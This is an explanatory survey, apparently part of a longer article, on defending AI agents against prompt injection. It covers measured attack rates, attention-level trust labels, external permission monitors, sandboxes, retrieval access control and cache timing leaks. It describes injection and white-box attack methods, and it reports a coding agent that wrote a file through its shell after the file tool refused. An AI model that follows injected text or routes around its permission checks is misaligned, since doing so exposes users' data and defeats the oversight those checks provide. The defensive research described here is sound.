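| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no added safeguards | 200 | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Indirect injection | 1 | about 0.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Indirect injection | 100 | 4.8% |
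| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan test in Anthropic's system card | 15 | 5.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Gray Swan test in Anthropic's system card | 15 | 2.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan test in Anthropic's system card | 15 | 2.0% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Gray Swan's public tracker | 15 | 2.5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Gray Swan's public tracker | 15 | 2.3% |

VentureBeat reports the Opus 4.6 figures from Anthropic's February 2026 system card, the document in which a developer describes a model's tests and risks. Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, so the rate depends heavily on what the agent is doing. The figures for Mythos Preview are from *Section 8*, a set of notes on that model's card. With extended thinking, in which the model writes out its reasoning first, the rate after 100 attempts was slightly higher, at 6.1%.

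The Decoder reports the results for Opus 5 and the models Anthropic compared it with. It also reports that attacks on Opus 5's browser agents failed in all 129 test scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample of real use, zero successes would still be consistent with a true success rate of up to 2.3%, at the 95% confidence level.

The public tracker offers a check on developers' own tests. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for security flaws, launched it in December 2026. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Anthropic's models came close behind the two Gemini models, while attackers compromised Nvidia's open Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports a rate of 64.7% for Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights are also public. Nvidia's model came last on this test, although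 Nvidia helped Gray Swan develop 12 of its tests.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* explains that the company collects attacks through public competitions and keeps its test items private so that developers cannot train on them. This makes the tests harder than a published list of attacks. But an attack written for an earlier model is not adaptive in Nasr and colleagues' sense, so the same model could have a 2.3% rate on this test and a 96% rate on theirs.

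### The case for training

Training can help with the semantic gap, because a trained model can recognise a fraudulent payment request that a mail server would deliver. The training applies in every application that uses the model, including those whose developers have written no security rules. Training also helps with unforeseen tasks, for which an administrator could not have decided in advance which actions to permit.

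In tests of computer use, the success rate of a single attack fell from 17.8% for Opus 4.6 to 0.43% for Mythos Preview, according to *Section 8*. In browser tests, the share of environments that attackers breached fell from 80.41% to 0.68%, or one in 148. This makes an ordinary user who meets an occasional malicious web page much safer. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues for treating the model as untrusted, but accepts that robust models reduce the burden on other defences.

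### How a low rate grows with repeated attempts

A low success rate gives less protection against somebody who can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

Take GPT-6 Sol's 2.87% as the chance for a single indirect attack, and compare it with a rate of 0.1%:

| Attempts | *p* = 2.87% | *p* = 0.1% |
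|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 25% | 1.0% |
| 25 | 52% | 2.5% |
| 100 | 95% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 63% |

By contrast, a correctly working processor blocks a forbidden read no matter how many times a program tries it, so *p* is 0 and the result is 0 for every *n*.

The published figures show that the independence assumption does not hold. With *p* = 17.8%, the formula predicts that 86% of attacks on Opus 4.6 succeed within ten attempts, but the measured rate was only 78.6% after 200. For Mythos Preview, it predicts 9.5% after 100 attempts, about twice the measured 4.8%.

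The usual explanation for such a difference is that some situations are much more vulnerable than others. Suppose attacks succeed 2% of the time in one situation out of twenty and never in the rest. The average success rate for a single attempt is then 0.1%, but after 100 attempts the attacker has succeeded in 87% of the vulnerable situations, or 4.3% of all situations. These rates are close to the Mythos Preview figures, although other patterns could produce them too. A person whose work falls in the vulnerable group would have little protection, despite the low average success rate.

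The formula can also underestimate the danger because it treats each attempt as a fresh draw from the same collection. An adaptive attacker learns from failures, so later attempts may be more likely to succeed. An attacker with many possible victims also does not need to defeat any particular one. If a 2% success rate within 15 attempts applied to 1,000 people's assistants, the attacker would compromise 20 of them on average. This average does not require the outcomes to be independent, but it does assume that the test resembles real use.

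A company can limit repeated attempts by blocking suspicious senders or suspending accounts, but these measures are less effective if the attacker can practise elsewhere. An attacker can run a model with public weights on their own machine and test attacks against it without the company's knowledge, whereas practising on a commercial service risks detection.

Better training may continue to lower the rates, and no theorem shows where the improvement must stop. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* conjectures that persistent attackers will always get past defences that rely on the model to separate instructions from data. According to The Decoder, OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that developers may never fully solve prompt injection.

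## Trust levels built into a language model's architecture

A model trained to respect role markers still uses an attention formula with no term for a token's source. *Instructional Segment Embedding* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) points out that only the few marker tokens carry that information, and that its effect is likely to weaken over a long text. Some researchers have therefore changed the network itself. The application can already distinguish the system prompt written by Bob's company from a supplier's letter, so it labels every token with its source, and the network uses the label in its computation. Because the application assigns the labels, the supplier can't choose them through the wording of the letter.

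### Labels in the token vectors

Wu and colleagues add a second vector to each token's usual embedding. This vector, called a segment embedding, depends only on the token's source. The model learns four of them during fine-tuning: for system instructions, user instructions, data and its own output. The word "approve" therefore enters the network as one vector if a user types it and as another if it appears in a letter the model is reading.

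In one set of tests, Wu and colleagues injected an instruction to print the word "hacked". After fine-tuning on ordinary examples, models with segment embeddings resisted 66% of these attacks on average, compared with 51% for models that had only reserved markers. When the training examples included attacks, both kinds of model resisted more than 99% of similar attacks. But when the researchers put the attack text in a different part of the data, models with segment embeddings resisted 90% of attacks and those with only reserved markers resisted 83%. They acknowledge that the method gives limited protection against adaptive attacks.

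A source label added only at the network's input can weaken in later layers. *Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations* (2025) therefore adds a source vector at every layer, and each layer learns its own set of vectors.

*ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) rotates the vectors of data tokens by 90 degrees. It splits each vector into pairs of numbers and replaces each pair (*a*, *b*) with (−*b*, *a*), so (3, 1) becomes (−1, 3). The new vector has the same length as the old one but is perpendicular to it. Fine-tuning then trains the model to process both rotated and unrotated vectors.

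Across six models, ASIDE scored 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points higher than reserved markers on the SEP separation test, without any attacks in the training data. The average success rate of injected instructions fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one test, but only from 45% to 36% on another. Segment embeddings did little better than markers in these experiments. A simple classifier could perfectly distinguish data from instructions at the first layer with both ASIDE and segment embeddings, but much of this advantage disappeared in later layers with segment embeddings.

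Both methods give the network information about where a token came from but don't restrict what it does with the token. ASIDE has also worked poorly in agents. In *Heads of Security*, Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that an agent trained with ASIDE mostly failed to produce usable tool calls and completed only 10% of tasks on AgentDojo. Three of ASIDE's developers took part in that study.

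### Provenance-Aware Transformers

Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026), in *Origin Is All You Need*, go further and put a restriction into attention itself. Their design, called Provenance-Aware Transformers, borrows the idea of rings from operating systems:

| Ring | Source of the token | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Operator's system prompt | Sets the policy |
| 1 | The model's own earlier output | The model may build on it |
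| 2 | The user, and other text the application permits | Ordinary material for the task |
| 3 | Untrusted outside text | Suppressed, whatever it contains |

The ring number *r* enters the computation in two places. The first resembles a segment embedding. If *e*ᵢ is the usual vector for token *i*, the network receives

*x*ᵢ = *e*ᵢ + α*o*[*r*ᵢ],

where *o*[*r*] is a learned vector for each ring, called the origin embedding. The learned number α starts at 0.1 and can grow during training, so that the ring's contribution does not become too small to matter.

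The ring number then enters every attention calculation. When token *i* draws on token *j*, the attention logit becomes

*s*ᵢⱼ = *q*ᵢ · *k*ⱼ / √*d* + *B*[*r*ᵢ, *r*ⱼ].

*B* is a table of sixteen numbers called the origin attention bias. It looks like an access matrix, with a row for the ring of the token that reads and a column for the ring of the token it reads from. Before the second stage of training, the table has these values, where δ is a large positive constant:

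| Reading token | Ring 0 | Ring 1 | Ring 2 | Ring 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ring 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −δ |
| Ring 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −δ |
| Ring 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The −δ in row 1 discourages the model from drawing on untrusted text as it writes. The −δ in row 2 discourages it from doing so indirectly. If Bob's question comes after the letter, the question's tokens could otherwise take in information from the letter and pass it on to the answer. Row 0 needs no restriction, because the system prompt comes first and no token can draw on later ones. The zeros elsewhere mean that the bias initially does not rank the system prompt above the user. That ranking is left to training.

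Adding these components to a finished model disturbs its existing abilities, so Zhang and colleagues train it in two stages. The first uses 105,000 labelled examples of conversation, multiple-choice questions, mathematics and programming to restore general ability and teach the model what the labels mean. Two extra terms in the loss push the vectors for rings 0 and 2 towards perpendicular directions and make the ring 0 vector longer. The second stage uses 60,200 examples, of which 24,079 contain an injected instruction. The model learns to answer these as if the injection were absent.

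### Results for the ring design

Zhang and colleagues compared the ring design with the unmodified model and with ordinary fine-tuning on attack examples without the ring components. These are the attack success rates for Llama-3-8B:

| Test | Unmodified | Ordinary fine-tuning | Ring design |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEP items similar to the training data | 32.50% | 0.80% | 0.69% |
| PI-Attack | 21.30% | 2.32% | 0.03% |
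| DataSentinel's test set | 24.14% | 8.62% | 0.00% |
| Math-Tutor | 17.22% | 0.33% | 0.00% |
| GCG (white-box) | 50.71% | 3.19% | 1.44% |
| NeuExe (white-box) | 48.44% | 19.69% | 1.56% |

The ring components make almost no difference on familiar attacks. They help more on the next three tests, whose tasks and styles of attack were not in the training data. The DataSentinel percentages fit a set of only 58 attacks, so the true rate could be as high as 5% even though the measured rate is zero.

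In a white-box attack, the attacker uses the model's weights to search for text that makes the model obey. GCG and NeuExe each ran for 2,000 steps, looking for one string that would work in many cases. Zhang and colleagues attribute the attacks' low success rates to the fact that no string can change a token's ring. But an attacker can still try to raise the other part of the attention logit, *q* · *k* / √*d*, which depends on the text.

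To measure usefulness, another language model compared answers to 805 general requests with those of the unmodified model. A score of 50% means equal quality:

| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Ring design |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-360M | 57.1% | 49.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | 58.1% | 48.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.7% | 60.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 28.0% | 42.7% |

Mistral's answers worsened with the ring design, but they worsened more with ordinary fine-tuning, so the ring components are probably not the main cause. On Llama, the ring design scored nine points below ordinary fine-tuning, although Zhang and colleagues consider the two statistically indistinguishable.

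Nearly all the protection comes from the bias. When the researchers set *B* to zero in the finished Llama model, attacks succeeded far more often than against the unmodified model, at rates of 72% on SEP, 78% on PI-Attack, 90% on DataSentinel's set and 68% on Math-Tutor. A likely reason is that the bias hid most of the injected text during the second stage, so the model never had to learn to ignore it. Skipping the first stage barely changed Llama's resistance to attack, but its usefulness score fell to 28.7%.

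### Attention biases and page tables

The ring design has two of the properties that make a page table effective: an attacker cannot change the label, and the network checks it in every layer whenever one token attends to another. But a finite bias only reduces the influence of a forbidden read, whereas a page table blocks it.

Suppose that the model is choosing between one trusted token and one untrusted token with equal logits. Without a bias, each gets a weight of 0.5. Zhang and colleagues do not publish the size of δ, so take a bias of −10 as an illustration. The untrusted token's weight is then

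e⁻¹⁰ / (1 + e⁻¹⁰) ≈ 0.00005.

If the attacker finds wording that raises the untrusted token's logit by 10, the bias and the increase cancel out, and the weight returns to 0.5. A bias of minus infinity behaves differently, because e^−∞ is 0 and no finite increase can change that:

| Increase in the untrusted token's logit | Weight with no bias | Weight with bias −10 | Weight with bias −∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
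| 0 | 0.5 | 0.00005 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 15 | almost 1 | 0.993 | 0 |

Wording can raise a logit only so far, because the network rescales its vectors at each layer. A large enough finite bias could therefore work like an infinite one in a given model, but someone would have to find that model's limit and check that training had not reduced the bias below it.

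An infinite bias, or mask, is the closest equivalent to a page-table check. Models already use one to stop tokens from drawing on later tokens. Attention is the only step that moves information between tokens, so if the mask covers every layer and no intermediate token passes the information on, no change to the wording of the untrusted text can affect the answer. This property is called noninterference. The length of the untrusted text may still affect the answer if it shifts the positions of later tokens.

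The mask must also block reading in the right direction. *Can AI Keep a Secret?* (Gupta, 2025) proposes a mask for existing models and reports that none of 346 attack prompts succeeded. But the published formula stops less trusted tokens from reading more trusted ones, while the accompanying proof requires the opposite. As printed, the rule protects secrecy, like "no read up", although the aim was integrity. It hides the system prompt from a web page but still lets more trusted text read the web page.

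Even with a perfect mask, the comparison with hardware rings is loose. A Multics program in a low-numbered ring could read almost anything, whereas *B* discourages rings 1 and 2 from reading ring 3, which is closer to Biba's "no read down". The ring design also labels everything the model writes as ring 1, even a sentence copied from the supplier's letter, but Multics would have kept the less trusted ring number with a copied address.

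### Why a complete mask is rarely useful

Bob's word processor works without access to the kernel's memory, but his assistant has to read the supplier's letter to summarise it. If a mask hides the letter from every token that contributes to the answer, the effect is the same as leaving the letter out.

Attention has no equivalent of the no-execute bit, which lets a program read data that the processor will not run. When a token attends to the letter, later layers may treat the information it receives as a fact to report or as an instruction to follow, and the bias applies equally to both.

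Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026) formalize the problem in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*. If a token that affects a decision, such as whether to call a tool, gives any positive weight to untrusted text, that text enters the computation behind the decision. Forbidding all influence would rule out ordinary question answering, so they propose a weaker requirement. A decision may depend on the meaning of untrusted text but not on its encoding, so adding a meaningless string should not change the decision. They argue that finite training cannot guarantee even this for every encoding. A particular model may still resist most attacks, and the result does not cover hard masks or decisions made outside the model.

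The same choice arises in classical integrity models. *Composable Trust for Language Models* (Shkolnikov, 2026) contrasts a strict "no read down" rule with the low-water-mark rule, which allows the read but lowers the trust level of the result. Under the second rule, the assistant could summarise the letter, but the system would treat the summary as no more trustworthy than the letter.

Shilov and colleagues measured the trade-off by applying one fixed bias to all tool output in GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. They used two sets of simulated agent tasks, both containing attacks. The biases below are relative to trusted text:

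| Bias on tool output | AgentDojo: tasks completed | AgentDojo: attacks succeeded | AgentDyn: tasks completed | AgentDyn: attacks succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.4 | 60.8% | 11.1% | 50.5% | 24.3% |
| −2.4 | 50.8% | 1.5% | 31.6% | 5.0% |
| −3.3 | 22.6% | below 0.4% | 2.7% | below 0.4% |

A bias of −3.3, much weaker than the −10 in the example above, stopped nearly all the attacks but also most of the agent's work.

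### How Zhang and colleagues labelled the attacks

The ring design appears to avoid this trade-off, with attack rates near zero and little loss of quality. The labels in its data may explain this result. To build the training examples, Zhang and colleagues inserted an injected instruction at a random place in a document, then labelled the instruction ring 3 and the rest of the document ring 2. The SEP test items come from the same collection, and the description of a later jailbreak experiment suggests that the other tests followed the same pattern.

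For the supplier's letter, this would require the application to label the honest paragraphs as permitted text and the one malicious sentence as untrusted. A real application could not do this, because the whole letter comes from the same source. If it could identify the malicious sentence, it could delete it instead of labeling it.

The low success rates therefore show that the model can ignore text that somebody has already identified as an attack. The comparison with ordinary fine-tuning is also uneven, because the model without ring components had to recognise the attack from its wording. The white-box results have the same weakness if the attackers' strings also carried the ring 3 label.

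For real use, Zhang and colleagues recommend a simpler policy of putting all untrusted outside text in ring 3. They acknowledge that the model then suppresses legitimate text in that ring too, and suggest adding rings for sources with different levels of trust. That would help with a company's own database, but the supplier's letter would still be either suppressed or unprotected. The usefulness test does not measure this drawback because it consists of general requests that don't require the model to work from ring 3 documents.

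### A separate bias for each attention head

Shilov and colleagues label all tool output as untrusted, which an application can do without recognising an attack. Their method, Heads of Security, learns a separate set of biases for each attention head, one of the many attention calculations that each layer runs in parallel. Heads tend to specialise. Some help the model follow instructions, while others copy or retrieve information. With separate biases, a head involved in following instructions can give the letter very little weight while others continue to use it. Training changes only these biases, which amount to 46,080 numbers in a model with 70 billion parameters.

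This improved the trade-off between completing tasks and resisting attacks. On AgentDojo, GPT-OSS-20B completed 59.6% of tasks while 1.1% of attacks succeeded. With a fixed bias that had a similar attack success rate, it completed only 50.8%. The results varied with the task and the model. The larger Llama-3.3-70B completed 58.5% of AgentDojo tasks when no attacks were present, up from 53.7%, but its score on AgentDyn fell from 33.7% to 18.3%.

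The researchers also trained a second language model to write injections through trial and error. Its best attacks succeeded 97% of the time against the unmodified GPT-OSS-20B, 85% against a version trained with a form of SecAlign, and 10% against Heads of Security. The 10% figure may overstate the defence's strength, because an attacker trained directly against Heads of Security succeeded too rarely during training to learn much, and ended up weaker than one trained against SecAlign.

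A white-box attack did much better. For each test case, it searched for a string of 120 tokens that would make the model obey, and it eventually succeeded in more than half the cases. With Heads of Security, the attacker needed about three times as much computing power to reach that point. The attack could still succeed, as the two-token example suggests, because the biases are finite and some heads still read the untrusted text. Even an infinite bias on selected heads would leave an indirect route, since the remaining heads can copy information from the letter into the vectors of trusted tokens, which every head can read in the next layer.

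Teaching a model to ignore injected instructions can also make it less likely to report them. When Shilov and colleagues asked GPT-OSS-20B to summarise emails and flag any injected instructions, the unmodified model flagged 11.0% of them and the protected one flagged 3.1%. The labels cannot identify which outside instructions a user wants the model to follow. If Bob asks an agent to install a program using the instructions on the program's website, the agent has to follow text that the application has labelled as untrusted.

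## Permission checks outside the model

An agent that has to follow some outside instructions, such as those on a program's website, will sometimes follow the wrong ones. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* therefore recommends treating the model as potentially hostile, the way an operating system treats a user's program. Ordinary software between the model and its tools would check each proposed action against an explicit policy. The goal is to block forbidden actions whether they result from a stranger's hidden instruction, a mistake, or an unwanted aim the model acquired in training.

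When permission checks run outside the model, the trusted computing base includes the operating system, the policy and the monitor that applies it, but not the model. The monitor must safely handle anything the model sends it, just as a kernel must with any system call. The position paper examined eleven real attacks on agents. In all eleven, information flowed somewhere it should not have, and in six the agent had more authority than its task required.

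### One tool call from proposal to refusal

Suppose Alice, the payroll clerk, asks the company's AI assistant to summarise a supplier's letter. The letter contains a hidden instruction to email the payroll file to an outside address, and the model follows it.

1. The model writes a tool call, which names the email tool, the recipient and the attachment. This is only text, so it has no effect yet.
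2. The harness, the program that runs the model and carries out its tool calls, passes the call to the monitor.
3. The monitor gets the user's identity from Alice's login session and ignores anything the model wrote about who is asking.
4. The monitor looks for a rule that permits the call. The policy lets the assistant email Alice's colleagues, but no rule lets it send attachments outside the company.
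5. The monitor refuses, and the harness adds an error message to the model's context. If the recipient had been a colleague, the harness would have sent the email itself, with a password the model never sees.

Step 4 applies the principle of fail-safe defaults. In guidance reported in Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control*, specialists at Amazon's cloud business and the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, consider refusing tool calls by default the most important design pattern for securing agents.

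The assistant is a confused deputy, like the compiler in Hardy's story. The letter's author has no right to the payroll file, but Alice does, and the assistant acts with her authority. The monitor limits which of Alice's rights a deceived model can use. It does not make the model harder to deceive, and the letter could still make the model write a false summary.

### A rule in a prompt and a sandbox

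A developer might instead write "never send payroll data outside the company" in the system prompt. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-0 by Default*, applied Anderson's three requirements for a reference monitor to rules like this and to operating-system sandboxes:

| Requirement | Rule in the system prompt | Operating-system sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Always invoked | Nothing forces the model to apply the rule before it acts. | The kernel checks each file or connection the agent tries to open. |
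| Tamper-proof | Untrusted text in the same context window can override the rule. | The kernel keeps the limits where the agent cannot write. |
| Small enough to verify | The rule's effect depends on billions of weights. | The policy can be short, but the kernel may be huge. |

The prompt rule meets none of Anderson's three requirements. Li and colleagues judge that the sandbox meets all three, but for the third they asked only whether somebody can check the policy in advance. That requirement also covers the code that enforces the policy. The 948 flaws that OpenAI's model found in the Linux kernel suggest that a sandbox relying on the kernel does not meet it.

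Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, tested three models with a prompt that told them to require explicit approval before any dangerous action. They still permitted 78.1% of openly dangerous operations and 94.7% of disguised ones. These rates are probably too high, because Jing assumed that an agent working alone would approve its own request, and so counted a request for approval as permission. Some of the counted failures may therefore be cases where the model followed the prompt. The models were also inconsistent when given the same case five times. Even with the randomness setting at zero, their answers agreed only 49–71% of the time, depending on the model.

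### Coding agents compared with operating systems

Coding agents read and write files, run shell commands and start other programs, usually on a programmer's own computer. Li and colleagues took a list of 116 mechanisms from operating-system textbooks and looked for an equivalent of each in these agents:

| Result | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Works much as it does in an operating system | 11 |
| Exists, but its protection depends on the model or on a check that another route avoids | 26 |
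| Exists, but behaves differently | 14 |
| Missing | 65 |

Most of the missing mechanisms are protections, such as privilege levels within the agent, resource limits, and a log that the agent cannot alter. Only four of the 11 matches are protections, and all four operate at the boundary between the agent and the computer. Inside the agent, a user's request, a web page and a downloaded extension can all trigger actions with the user's full authority.

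The total of 65 is only a rough measure of risk, since it counts a missing debugger the same as missing privilege levels. Most of the verdicts rest on the researchers' reading of each product's documentation and design. They tested 25 mechanisms in experiments. The results matched their analysis for 16 and refined it for seven. The other two, which they had classed as missing, turned out to exist in a weak form.

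The experiments used Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI. In some runs, a script replaced the model and issued tool calls directly, which showed what the harness would block regardless of the model's behaviour.

The main finding was that permission checks applied to individual tools rather than to the whole process. For example, one agent's file tool refused to write outside the project's folder, but its shell tool could write to the same place. When a real model controlled this agent, it wrote the file through the shell in all five runs, in four of them after the file tool had refused. The model was trying another way to finish its task, and no attacker was involved. Two agents had web tools that checked which machine they were contacting, but shell commands could reach the same machine without a check. A kernel avoids this problem by applying the same limits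 to a process whichever tool it uses.

The file result comes from a mode where the user has turned off approval prompts. In their normal modes, Codex CLI blocked such writes with a kernel sandbox, and Claude Code asked the user first.

The agents also trusted records that they could edit. When the researchers added a false entry to a saved session, all three agents loaded the entry as if the user had typed it. An attacker would need write access to the user's files to do this, but the agent often has that access. An operating system prevents such tampering by keeping its security contexts where processes cannot write.

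The harness can have ordinary bugs too. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) collects 446 published security advisories about the source code of one agent, OpenClaw. Every part of OpenClaw's harness runs with the user's full authority, so a bug in the code that reads the model's output can do as much damage as a bug in the permission check.

### What a monitor and a sandbox achieved

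Jing built a monitor with 1,635 lines of code and 17 rules, then tested it on 313 cases. The tests assume that an attacker already controls the agent, so they measure only what happens after the model proposes an action. The main result covers 117 disguised attacks, such as commands that refer to a protected file in an unusual way:

| Protection | Attacks that succeeded | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
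| None | 115 | 98.3% |
| Rules that examine the text of commands | 51 | 43.6% |
| Full monitor | 36 | 30.8% |
| Full monitor and operating-system sandbox | 9 | 7.7% |

The sandbox accounts for about a quarter of the total fall, and it stopped three quarters of the attacks that got past the monitor. A monitor that reads commands has to recognise every way to name a file, much as an escaping function has to allow for everything the SQL parser might do. The kernel instead checks the file the command tries to open.

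The last row comes from a simulation of the sandbox. When Jing ran attacks against the real one, five of the 66 that gave a usable result succeeded, or 7.6%. The similar rates are partly a coincidence, because none of the five attacks that the simulation had predicted would succeed actually did. Better evidence of the sandbox's value comes from 88 attacks that Jing tried both with and without it. Of these, 45 ran only without the sandbox, and none ran only with it.

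The full system blocked six of 54 legitimate tasks, or 11.1%, while the monitor alone blocked none. The six failed because the monitor and the sandbox had different lists of folders that the agent could write to, so better configuration might prevent many of these failures.

The 7.7% figure excludes openly dangerous operations. For those, Jing reports a "false allow" rate of 23.0% for the full system, which is consistent with 17 of the 74 in the test set. The monitor would have referred some of these 17 to a person, perhaps, because Jing again counted a request for approval as permission.

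The tests also showed that, in an early version, an attacker could get a script approved and then change it before it ran. The same kind of race occurs when a kernel reads a user's data twice and the data changes between the reads. The final version ties each approval to the exact bytes of the script and accepts that approval only once.

### Mandatory access control for agents

A rule about a single tool call may not be enough. If an agent asks to unlock the front door, the right decision depends on whether the owner or a stranger prompted the request. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presented SEAgent, a mandatory access control system whose policy language borrows from SELinux. Agents and databases have labels, and an administrator also labels each tool according to what it acts on, what it does, how sensitive the operation is,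 and whether its output is private or untrusted.

While the agents work, SEAgent builds a graph of the information flows between them and their tools. Before each tool call, it checks the graph for forbidden paths. One rule blocks a sensitive action if unverified content from an outside tool could have influenced it. Another blocks sensitive actions that originate with an unverified agent.

In one example, a user installs a web search agent from an unverified source. The search agent asks the trusted agent that controls the smart lock to open the front door. The lock agent is allowed to open the door, so a check of that agent's rights alone would pass. But the graph contains a path from the search agent through the lock agent to the door, so SEAgent blocks the call.

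On AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 39.1% of the time against an unprotected agent and never against SEAgent. In a separate set of 214 ordinary tasks, SEAgent wrongly blocked two and was about as accurate as the unprotected agent overall.

The perfect score depends on correct labels and on rules that Ji and colleagues wrote for the types of attack they tested. In both wrongly blocked tasks, the agent had read Wikipedia, which they had labelled unverified. They suggest labelling it trusted in real use, but anyone can edit Wikipedia, so this would let in the attacks the rule is meant to stop. The same rule could prevent Alice's assistant from paying a genuine invoice that arrived by email. SEAgent also allows any call that matches no rule, so an attack its administrator did not foresee may succeed.

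### What the model may read

Controlling a model's actions does not stop it from telling Bob what it has read. Many companies use retrieval, in which an application searches their documents for passages relevant to a question and adds them to the model's context window. If the search covers every document, a question from Bob about salaries may retrieve the payroll file. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) notes that ordinary permission rules can hardly constrain a model's answer once the text is in its context window.

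The application should therefore apply Bob's permissions to the search itself. If the payroll file never enters the context, no question can extract it from there. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) compares three methods:

- **Separate indexes.** Each group of users has its own searchable collection. This gives the strongest protection, but the company has to store many documents more than once.
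- **Filtering during the search.** Each passage carries a record of who may read it. Most search systems support this, but a change in permissions means updating every affected passage.
- **Filtering after the search.** The application removes forbidden passages before the model sees them. This is the easiest to build but the weakest, because nothing else protects the data if the filter fails.

A company can combine them, for example by using separate indexes for its most sensitive files and both filters for the rest.

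Some systems use AI to judge what a user should see. The survey *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026) reports that one such filter scored 0.89 on a scale where 1 means no errors, while a simple fixed filter scored 0.93 to 0.94.

None of these methods can control access to data that a model learned in training. A search retrieves a particular document, so the application can check that document's access list first. But training combines the effects of all the documents in one set of weights, which the model uses to answer everyone. No separate part of the weights holds the payroll file, so the company has nothing to attach an access list to. If it trains a model on payroll records, it should assume that any user might extract some of them. It is safer to train only on documents that every user may read and leave the rest to retrieval.

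### Timing leaks from shared caches

A model provider can also leak information between customers through the speed of its responses. Providers often store the key and value vectors that attention computes for a prompt and reuse them when another prompt starts with the same text, which saves work and lets the response begin sooner. *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) explains that shared caches look up entries by text alone, regardless of who sent the prompt. If a stranger sends a guess at how Alice's prompt begins, a fast response suggests that somebody recently sent the same text. A check on each request would not reveal this side channel, because the stranger is allowed to send the prompt.

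In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (2025), Gu, Li and colleagues tested 17 providers in September and October 2024. One account sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters, and another sent a prompt that began with the first 95% of them. The researchers compared response times for the second prompt with those for entirely new prompts. They detected caching at eight providers, seven of which shared a cache among all their customers. After they reported the problem, at least five providers made changes.

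The leak can return if customers use a relay, a company that forwards requests to several providers. *KeyPooling* (Sun, Cai and colleagues, 2026) found that relays often send many customers' requests through one account. The provider then treats them as a single customer, even if it keeps separate caches for its own customers. The researchers tested 28 model listings on OpenRouter, a large relay, and found leaks between accounts in 12. Often the attacker can only confirm a guess about a long text, but in one controlled test the researchers recovered a short unknown text step by step.

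A separate cache for each customer prevents these leaks, but *Mirage* (2026) points out that it also loses the savings from text that many customers share. Sun and colleagues propose sharing only the public text at the start of a prompt, such as a coding agent's standard instructions. They estimate that this would raise costs by 1.7–2.5%.

### Policies for open-ended tasks

External checks need a policy, which is hard to write for an agent. A phone app does a fixed set of jobs, so its developer can list the permissions it needs, but an agent's job depends on the user's request and may change as the work proceeds. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* acknowledges that nobody has a reliable way to turn an ordinary request into an exact policy. A language model could write the policy, but if it misunderstood the request, the monitor would enforce the wrong rules.

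*Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, discusses granting each permission only for the task that needs it and withdrawing it afterwards. It lists this as an open research problem, partly because it would be inconvenient for recurring jobs, such as updating a calendar every day from incoming email.

An administrator can write some broad rules without predicting the task. One is that no agent should have private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate with outsiders all at once. Alice's assistant had all three, and removing any one would have protected the payroll file. But the rule would also prevent the assistant from looking up an invoice to reply to a supplier's email.

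A series of permitted actions can also have a forbidden result. Sending a spreadsheet to a supplier may be harmless unless the agent has just copied salaries into it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) notes that the information needed to judge an action may not be in the action itself. Agents can also do more than the user wanted without exceeding their permissions, as several software practitioners reported in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026).

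### Approval without reading

If no rule settles a case, the monitor can ask the user, but people often approve requests that they should refuse. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated agent. It proposed 18 actions over a day, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. Participants took part in one of three arrangements:

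| Arrangement | Prompts about the seven actions that participants approved |
|---|---|
| Participant approves every action | 40% |
| A model reviews actions first and refers some to the participant | 46% |
| Participant sets rules in advance | 67% |

The reviewing model referred all seven actions to participants, who then approved nearly half of them. In the third group, participants could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 81% of their rules, so they still had to make most of the decisions during the task.

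These rates partly reflect actions that participants may have thought helpful. In the first group, 30 of 34 people let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight. Without that action, the group's approval rate falls from 40% to 32%. The agent had no access to real money or data, so people might be more careful with their own accounts. But the session was short, and people who see such prompts every day may pay less attention.

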